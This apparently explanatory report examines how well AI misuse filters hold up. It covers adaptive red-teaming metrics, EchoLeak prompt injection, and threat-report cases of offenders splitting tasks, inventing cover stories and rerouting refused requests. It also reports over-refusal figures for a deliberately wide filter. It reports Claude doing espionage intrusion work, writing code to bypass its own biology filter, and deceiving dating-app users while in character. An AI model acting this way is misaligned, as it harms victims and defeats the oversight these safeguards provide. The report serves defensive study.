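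Classifiers that covered more subjects would probably raise more false alarms. UK AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against in subjects with few legitimate uses. Few people have a good reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, but many programmers need help finding security flaws. A company that applied the same method to hacking would have to block more legitimate work or miss more attacks.

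Automation may also make hours of human effort a less useful measure of security. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that month, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes that had run from April to September. Such a system can help Anthropic fix weaknesses sooner, but an attacker with a similar one could do the work of many human testers.

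### Conversations the classifiers didn't cover

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The refusal rates and red-teaming results don't account for such gaps, because they measure performance only while the classifiers are running.

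Anthropic has since added a layer that covers more kinds of harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. Claude names the type of harm, gives the conversation a priority for human review and explains its assessment in a sentence. Like the probe, this method saves money by reusing work the model has already done.

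On Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. The false-positive rate was 1%, about 20 times the refusal rate of the final Constitutional Classifiers system. The check comes after the response, so it wouldn't block any answers. But human reviewers at a large service could read only a small share of the flagged conversations, and would have to rely on Claude's priority scores to choose which ones to read.

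## Testing filters against attackers who adapt

Anthropic's red-teaming took thousands of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in rewards. Most published tests use far less of both. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations of agents assume an attacker with a fixed strategy, and that most leave out the false-positive rate. Such tests can make a weak defence look strong. Several of the experiments below attack a model or an agent with no separate filter around it, but they raise the same measurement problems.

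### How a robustness figure is produced

A tester collects harmful requests, chooses the attacks, decides how many attempts to allow, and picks a person or a program to judge the results. The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the second can be far higher.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on who or what judges the replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put the same harmful requests to a model repeatedly, without rewording them. The success rate was 100% when a program counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in the researchers' own informal reading. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.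 *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that don't measure the same thing.

A static evaluation tests a defence against a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive evaluation lets the attacker change the attack to suit the defence. Static evaluations tend to overstate how well a new defence works, partly because its developers may have trained it on the same published attacks or similar ones.

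Attacks developed against one model also often fail against another. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 successful attacks on three models and replayed each one three times against every model. The attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against their original model, but in only 12% against the other two. A developer could therefore test a model on attacks developed against a different one and see most of them fail without having fixed anything.

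CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* compares old and new prompt injection attacks on an agent that used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on a sample of the tasks and tried them on the remaining tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

A fixed list of attack prompts can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a static test of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. As OpenAI points out, the earlier models were bound to do badly on it. Part of Astra's lead over them therefore comes from the choice of prompts.

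Static tests are still useful for finding failures. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) explicitly assumes an attacker who submits published jailbreaks and never adapts, to see whether detectors have gaps even then. A filter that fails such a test is weak, but passing doesn't show that it would stop an attacker who studies it.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers with the same number of attempts can have very different chances of evading a filter, depending on what they know about it. One may know nothing, another may see whether the filter blocked each attempt, and a third may also see the score it gave. The best-informed attacker knows the filter's design and can run a copy of it. Security researchers traditionally assume that attackers know the design, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret gets out.

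*False Floors* (2026) compares three simulated attackers who choose from a small set of ready-made attacks on several models:

| Attacker | Attack success | Attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed attack | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| Uses earlier results to choose one attack for all the models | 70.2% | 6.3% |
| Knows which model it faces and chooses an attack for each | 80.6% | 2.3% |

Earlier results did not help an attacker who had to use the same attack against every target. Knowing the target raised the success rate by about ten percentage points and led to fewer flags, so a better-informed attacker may also be harder to notice. The gain in success may be somewhat overstated because some attacks were not available for every model. The drop in flags came entirely from GPT-5.4.

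### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

A filter that stops 99% of attempts would therefore stop almost nobody who tried 500 times. If p is cut by a factor of ten, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. For a 50% chance, the attacker needs 69 attempts when p is 1% and 693 when p is 0.1%.

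Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction.

**Some requests are harder than others.** Suppose a filter lets through 2% of attempts at one harmful request and none at another, for an average of 1%. After 500 attempts at each, the attacker will almost certainly have an answer to only the first, so the success rate is 50%. Applied to the 1% average, the formula predicts 99.3%. CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated its attacks on five tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25, whereas the formula predicts nearly 100%.

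*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own probability of success. The paper distinguishes an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random each time from one who keeps trying the same request. The average probability is the right figure for the first attacker but overstates the second attacker's chances. Repeated attempts therefore help most when the attacker would accept any of many harmful answers.

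Some attackers need an attack to work every time, such as those who want reliable help with a long process. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures this by counting a request as successfully attacked only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^k, so a jailbreak that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

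**Attackers learn from refusals.** Jain and colleagues tested two versions of an automated attacker, giving each 15 attempts per contest. The version that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while the version without that history won none. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

**Companies can respond to failed attempts.** If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker who loses an account after 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding before losing it, and would need 25 accounts to make 500 attempts. OpenAI also applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers risky, which lowers p for later attempts. These measures depend on the filter detecting the failed attempts and the company linking them to one person.

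Keeping the conversation history can be enough to help a defender. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker won 57% of contests when every attempt reached the defender as a new conversation, and 31% when the defender also received the earlier attempts. Anyone can open a new conversation, so a chatbot company needs to keep records for each account to get a similar benefit.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

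The main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* shows how much the number of scored attempts can change a result. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model does an office task, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to customers, while an attacking model controls part of what the defender reads. The attacker wins if the defender's output breaks a rule that a program can check, for example by containing a secret. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across a total of 945 contests, which lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw every reply, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

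| Rounds scored | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The table shows the share of contests in which the attacker had beaten each defender. Someone who scored only the first round would conclude that all three models were almost perfectly safe. Success was still rising at round 15, so even the last row isn't an upper limit. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher final figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

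If the attempts had been independent, the first-round rate of 0.3% would have grown to about 4.7% by round 15, less than half the actual figure. But attackers won only three contests in the first round, so that prediction is very uncertain. Comparing attackers with and without history gives better evidence of learning.

The results also depend on which model attacks. Against the same three defenders, Opus won 16.8% of its contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. An attacker model may refuse to write some attacks, so a low success rate can result from those refusals rather than from a strong defender.

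Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the averages did not show. In a larger follow-up on selected scenarios, attackers got Opus to reveal another user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. When the attacker invented an authority to overrule a decision, Gemini gave in 26 times out of 60 and Opus never did.

None of these contests included a separate runtime filter. In a related competition, participants built defences around one small open model. Attack success ranged from about 6% to 32% and was almost unrelated to how well the defences handled harmless tasks. The best defence gave a helpful answer to 97% of harmless questions at the first attempt. This suggests that better security need not cause many false refusals, although the harmless questions came from different scenarios and possibly from different versions of the defences.

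### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and USENIX Security accepted the paper for its 2026 conference.

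A low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only if somebody capable tried hard to raise it. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that developers try to break their own defences and make it easy for outsiders to do the same. They also found that automated attacks alone are insufficient. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition together succeeded in every case.

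Many of the successful attacks on the filters among the 12 defences looked harmless out of context. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the filters couldn't have caught these attacks without flagging much more legitimate text.

The attackers in these tests arguably had unrealistic resources. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so their results show what a determined attacker can achieve rather than what to expect from a casual user. They also gave their automated search the filters' confidence scores, which a company can hide. But hiding the scores would not have stopped every attack, because the human participants succeeded with limited feedback.

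Another reply is that many of the 12 defences were research prototypes. The filters were mostly small classifiers, though one was a commercial Google product, and none of the defences was a large layered system such as Constitutional Classifiers. Large companies' models have also failed under sustained attack. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents, and all 13 models failed at least once. One success in so many attempts is a much weaker result than a 90% success rate, but it shows that a model is not perfectly secure.

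The most persuasive reply is that a filter can be worth having even if people can break it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company could estimate the benefit. Red-teamers record how many harmful requests they fulfil as they spend more time evading the safeguards. The company then compares the time they needed with how long would-be attackers are likely to persist.

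Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot, of whom 900 would give up after a day, 90 after a week and ten after three months. A filter that takes an hour to evade stops none of them. One that takes two days stops 900, and one that takes two weeks stops 990. UK AISI found that one system took its experts 40 times as much effort to break as another. By this reasoning, that difference is valuable even though the experts eventually broke both.

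The ten people who remain may be the most dangerous, though. Evasion can also become much easier for everyone once somebody publishes or sells a working jailbreak. The company that Clymer and colleagues imagine therefore continues red-teaming after release, buys jailbreaks on black markets that a novice could afford, and updates its models every 24 hours. Without such work, the time needed to evade the filters could fall from an estimated two weeks to two minutes.

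Nasr and colleagues take the stricter view that a defence isn't secure in the sense that encryption is if a day's work on a cluster of processors can break it. That is true, but it doesn't contradict Clymer and colleagues, who ask how many people a defence will deter.

### Success by attacker budget

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports the results of one set of jailbreak tests over repeated attempts. Automated attackers converse with the model and change their approach based on its answers. The model succeeds over n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If the attempts were independent and the model failed each one with probability p, its success rate would be (1 − p)^n. A model that failed 1% of the time would score 99% for one attempt, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500.

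A curve of this kind is more useful than a single rate because readers can look up the rate for the attacker budget that worries them. OpenAI also used attackers that it had kept out of the model's training, so the model could not simply have learned their habits.

However, these tests exclude OpenAI's production filters and measure only the main model's own resistance. An attacker would probably do worse against the complete system, but the curve doesn't show how much worse, or how many harmless requests the filters would block.

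Other results in the card average over individual attempts. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection through outside material, the defender's success rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 of them for an even chance of beating GPT-5.6 Sol at least once, and about 330 for Astra. On the same assumption, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 65% chance of beating Astra at least once.

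The security company Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on 1,810 attacks from its earlier competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This estimate accounts for repeated attempts but not for attackers who learn from earlier ones, because Gray Swan chose the attacks beforehand.

OpenAI tested the model and its filters together in separate red-teaming. Its automated attackers could use the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users can't see. One part of the testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time for the target model alone. The searches found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. Four outside companies, which could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's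 severity criteria. These results are more relevant to the filters than the curve is, but OpenAI reports only the effort and outcome, so readers can't tell how the risk grows with each additional attempt.

### What a useful report would contain

A report on a filter should give the attack success rate for several numbers of attempts and say whether the attacker could learn from one attempt to the next. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attacks only when they are allowed the same number of queries, partly because repeated suspicious queries can expose a real attacker. The report should also state what the testers knew about the filter. A successful attack is less alarming if the attacker had seen the filter's scores and internal rules than if they had seen only refusals.

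Time matters as well as the number of attempts, since a program can make 500 attempts in minutes while an expert may spend a day preparing one. Clymer and colleagues also suggest a way to account for bans without constantly interrupting the testers. The company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds to their total time however long a separate team needed to get a new account.

The report should break results down by severity. CAISI's average of 57% covered tasks ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. A company could lower such an average by preventing the harmless emails without stopping the thefts.

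Finally, the report should state the false-positive rate at the threshold that the testers attacked. The survey of agent security gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but would be impractical because it flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. *Beyond AUROC* provides this information by comparing detectors at fixed false-positive rates of 5% and 1%.

One test in OpenAI's card shows why both figures are necessary. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, gave the safeguarded system a mixture of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Some of the gain in safety may have come from refusing more readily rather than from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

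## What attackers do outside the laboratory

Researchers attack filters to find their weaknesses, but real offenders have other goals, such as stealing data or swaying an election, and may stop at the first method that works. Most public evidence about these offenders comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have investigated and banned. A company can see what an account asked for and how its model replied, but it usually has to infer who was using the account and rarely sees what that person did elsewhere.

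The most detailed source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. It often writes that Claude or its "safeguards" refused a request without saying whether a runtime filter or the model's own training was responsible, so many of the cases are evidence about the whole system rather than its filters.

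### An espionage campaign divided into small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into their systems and sort through what it found. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

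The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Real security testers make many of the same requests, so a filter that judged each one separately would have had to block a lot of honest work to stop the campaign. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

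Anthropic observed the operators' cover story directly, but it inferred their link to the Chinese state and did not publish its evidence for that link in the report. It also doesn't say whether the operators invented the cover story after a refusal or had it ready from the start. If they had it ready, the campaign is an example of planning rather than adaptation to a filter's output. Anthropic doesn't report what the group did after the bans, and it can't see how the group used other companies' models.

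### A research platform that avoided the biology filter

A case from May 2026 gives much better evidence of adaptation. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study changes that help it spread and escape the immune system. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application came from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and the work was planned for a military research institute.

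The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request. Investigators followed up anyway and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers and had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the platform's location, and notified other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks the developers were working from new subscriptions under new identities. They changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if the platform sent Claude a question that Claude normally rejects. Claude wrote much of this code itself, because the developers presented the task as a way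 to reduce over-refusal.

The filter therefore blocked the requests it recognised, but its main effect may have been to send them elsewhere. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit later documents that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The scientists may well have seen the refusals as false alarms, and a legitimate virologist might also try another model after being refused.

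### Spyware built in pieces

Another user, whom Anthropic describes as Iranian, wanted spyware and fake login pages for use against people in Iran. The user worked through free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The resulting tools included a program that could record keystrokes and take screenshots.

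Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the nine-in-ten figure covers, and it gives no refusal rate for the smaller pieces. The high refusal rate did not prevent the user from completing the project. The company banned the accounts but doesn't say how it found them or whether the user returned. The 16 organisations may have helped the user avoid detection or simply provided more free use.

### Rewording, new accounts and outside tips

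In several influence operations, which try to manipulate public opinion while hiding who is behind them, people rephrased requests after a refusal. One operation, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, sold an election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform managed about 1,000 fake social media accounts and a fake news site. Claude refused some requests, including one involving a dossier that it identified as political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and continued building the same product. Anthropic's internal detection systems found the account, and Anthropic saw no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities.

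Four other cases from the same report show how much the responses and the routes to discovery varied:

| Operation | Response to refusals or account limits | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Replaced accusations against named people with claims from anonymous sources | Tip from outside researchers |
| Fake news for rural audiences in Bangladesh | One person rotated through 29 accounts | Internal investigation |
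| Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics | None reported | Tip from OpenAI about a returning offender |
| Software for guided weapons, from a group in Yemen | Hid the purpose and split work across sessions | Internal investigation |

Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the report from outside tips. Its own systems might have found both later, but the tips are direct evidence that an operation can run for some time without the company noticing.

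Some operations never needed to adapt to filters. A studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 users who were told they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic sampled the exchanges and found that Claude stayed in character in effectively all of them. A filter that reads one conversation at a time is unlikely to recognise such a scheme.

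### What OpenAI and Google add

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that resumed using ChatGPT after a ban. It asked ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, which it apparently intended to make with other companies' models. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users, apparently from China, who used or tried to use models from both OpenAI and another American company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. This doesn't show that refusals cause them to switch, since one model may be better at writing and another at making videos.

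Google also sees some attacks from the victim's side through Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's work and on the use of Gemini, Google's model. Google says it found an attacker with a previously unknown software exploit, and it infers that AI helped to develop the exploit. It says the discovery may have prevented a large attack. Investigators who start from an attack can find offenders whom no AI company has banned, although they may not be able to tell which model the offenders used.

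### Evidence that offenders test defences

Attackers routinely adapt to older kinds of security software. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 84% had used Claude for defence evasion, which means avoiding the security tools on a victim's computer. The figure does not measure attempts to get past Claude's own filters, known as jailbreaking.

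Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that automated this process. When a security product detected the malware, the group's AI agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer flagged it. Attackers who do this to antivirus software would probably be willing to do it to a language model's filter. But they can often test a copy of an antivirus product in private, which they can't do with a chatbot company's own filter.

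The closest real counterpart to Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer is an AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning. It sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get around the measures that hide that reasoning. Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. This is clear evidence that an attacker systematically searched for weaknesses in a live service, but we can infer little from it about ordinary scammers, because the laboratory had a large budget and could send thousands of requests.

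### EchoLeak: a filter that missed a demonstration

Security researchers, not criminals, discovered the best-documented failure of a prompt injection filter in a widely used product. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files, send confidential information to an outsider. They needed only to send the victim an email, which the victim did not have to open or click on. The attack took effect only when the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

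Microsoft had already deployed a classifier to detect prompt injection, but the demonstration email got past it and then past several other protections that should have stopped the data from leaving (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). This shows that the classifier was not enough to stop a capable researcher who studied the product. One successful demonstration isn't enough to estimate the miss rate, since the classifier may have blocked many cruder attacks.

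Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything. Nobody has reported its use against a customer. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* adds that Microsoft said in its disclosure that attackers had not exploited the flaw.

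Victims could not have confirmed this, because the attack gave no visible sign that data had left. Microsoft's statement presumably rests on its own records. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. Because it was a demonstration, it is good evidence of what an attacker could have done but doesn't show how often attackers try.

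The repair went beyond a better classifier. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began removing certain links and images from incoming outside content and added options to restrict when Copilot can use messages from outside an organisation. Like the exact checks on running programs, these rules don't require judging whether an email sounds malicious. However, Copilot may ignore an outside message that the user needs. Microsoft has since disclosed and fixed another flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-42824, that could also have revealed information to an outsider.

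### Do filters push offenders to other models?

If a filter drives offenders to a model without one, the company that runs the filter will see less misuse, but total misuse may barely change. Criminologists call this displacement. It matters especially for filters because people can download capable models and run them on their own computers, where no company can block a request or close an account.

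The most explicit example involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that wanted to train its own model on the hacking abilities of American ones. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, whose stronger safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The biology platform's fallback is equally direct evidence, because its developers wrote software to redirect the questions that Claude would refuse.

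Zhipu and the biology platform both moved to models with weaker safeguards, but neither clearly moved to a model with none. Zhipu's two substitutes were commercial products that still had safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the biology platform's alternatives included downloadable models.

The evidence about locally run models is weaker still. A consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and the finished system runs on local models. A researcher in China connected software for planning attacks on air defences to a model on an internal network while continuing to use Claude. Anthropic doesn't report that either used a local model to avoid a filter. A security service has reason to keep its data off an American company's servers even if that company's model would refuse nothing. Still, the Malian case shows the limit of a ban, which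 stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but left the surveillance system running.

Some criminals have gone to great trouble to use models that have filters. Some steal customers' access keys and sell them through resellers. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. These attackers apparently either valued a more capable model enough to accept its safeguards or expected to get around them.

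The harm from displacement also depends on how good the substitute is. In another biology case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says its filters confined the work to those models, and judges that the models gave mostly clerical help. If so, the filters did some good even though the researcher kept going. But Anthropic describes no blocked attempts on its stronger models, so its claim that the filters led the researcher to use the weaker ones is partly an inference.

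The cases are good evidence that some determined users move to models with weaker safeguards, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many offenders choose downloadable models because those have no filters. This is partly because companies can't see what users do after banning them, and developers of downloadable models usually can't see how people use their models.

### Why caught offenders are a misleading sample

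Companies' threat reports cover only the offenders they catch, so the reports undercount successful evasion. But they can also exaggerate how common adaptation is, because companies choose which cases to publish, and an offender who returns under 29 names makes a more interesting case than one who gives up after a refusal.

These hypothetical figures show how large the two effects can be. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a chatbot, and 200 of them adapt when the filter blocks them. The company catches 10% of those who adapt and 50% of the rest. It then publishes a report describing half of the adapters it caught, but only 1% of the others it caught.

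| Group | Adapt | Don't adapt | Share who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who tries | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Caught by the company | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Described in the report | 10 | 4 | 71% |

A reader of the report might conclude that most offenders adapt, while an employee who looked at every banned account might conclude that hardly any do. Neither could work out the true share without knowing how likely offenders are to be caught and to be described in the report.

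Larger datasets have the same problem. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, which probably leaves out many people who gave up quickly. They found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their risk score also depends partly on the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, so changes to those classifiers could have affected the scores.

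Published jailbreaks are misleading in the opposite direction. Researchers are rewarded for finding new attacks, and the best ones can be far more elaborate than an offender needs. Apart from the laboratory that tried 12,000 techniques, the people in Anthropic's cases mostly lied about their purpose, divided up their work, reworded requests or opened new accounts. None is known to have had anything like the filter scores that Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search. A published jailbreak shows that an attack is possible, and somebody may later copy it, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it to do harm. The known cases are mostly simple, but companies may be missing more sophisticated offenders.

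### What data would settle the question

A company could study a random sample of all the accounts its filter had blocked, rather than the most interesting ones. Reviewers would decide which requests were really harmful, and the company would record whether each user gave up, reworded the request, or came back under another name over the next three months. The study should include harmless users because they also reword requests after a false refusal, and without them the company could mistake ordinary frustration for evasion.

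That study would miss everyone who had evaded the filter from the beginning. The company could find some of them by using score-guided sampling on the traffic the filter allowed. Reviewers would need to see an account's activity over several weeks, because many of the operations looked harmless one request at a time. This approach wouldn't cover services that don't keep customers' conversations.

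Outside tips could help to estimate how many operations a company misses. Suppose outsiders identify 20 operations on its service, and the company had already found 15 of them. Its own methods then appear to catch about 75%. If it has found 90 operations in total, the true number would be about:

90 / 0.75 = 120

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but outsiders and the company would probably both find the careless operations first, so the real total would be higher than 120.

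To measure displacement, companies would have to compare records of the same offenders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did informally in the Kenyan case. A company could also introduce a stricter threshold for randomly chosen accounts first and see whether their users gave up, adapted or left. This experiment would be reasonable for spam, but hard to justify for weapons if it meant delaying protection on the other accounts. It also wouldn't show where the users who left had gone. Evidence about downloadable models would have to come mainly from investigations that begin with a crime, when the police or a security firm can examine the offender's computer.

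## Claude Fable 5: a wide filter, a reported bypass and a retuning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters it had deliberately set broad enough to flag many harmless requests. Over the next three months, users complained that the filters blocked too much, the US government restricted the model after a report that researchers had bypassed them, and Anthropic changed the filters at least four times.

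Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software (vulnerabilities) and at writing code that takes advantage of them (exploits). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable generally available model, did so in 8.8%.

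This gap made Opus 4.8 a suitable fallback, because it could answer most flagged questions well but was much less useful to an attacker. According to Anthropic's launch post, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice. Developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal instead, unless they have set up the fallback themselves. The cybersecurity filter has the same two-stage design as the latest Constitutional Classifiers, but it covers a subject in which far more people do legitimate work.

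### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Because of the safety margin, Anthropic's filters start blocking before requests become ambiguous, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, ambiguous requests start at 0.5, and an attacker has a disguise that lowers any score by 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, the disguise gets a request that would have scored 0.6 past the filter. If the threshold is 0.2, the filter still blocks that request, and the disguise helps only with requests that originally scored below 0.4, which are probably harmless. Lowd and Meek similarly found that raising their spam filters' thresholds made the filters easier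 to evade.

Anthropic later published the four categories of cybersecurity use that its classifiers are trained to tell apart. "Dual use" means an activity can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
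| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to understand it | Allow |

These categories affect what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. If a company hires a tester to attack its own network and Fable 5 refuses to help, the refusal is not a false positive by this definition, because the filter is intended to block such requests. The tester has still lost help with legitimate work, and a security analyst would call the refusal a benign trigger.

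### An average of less than 5%

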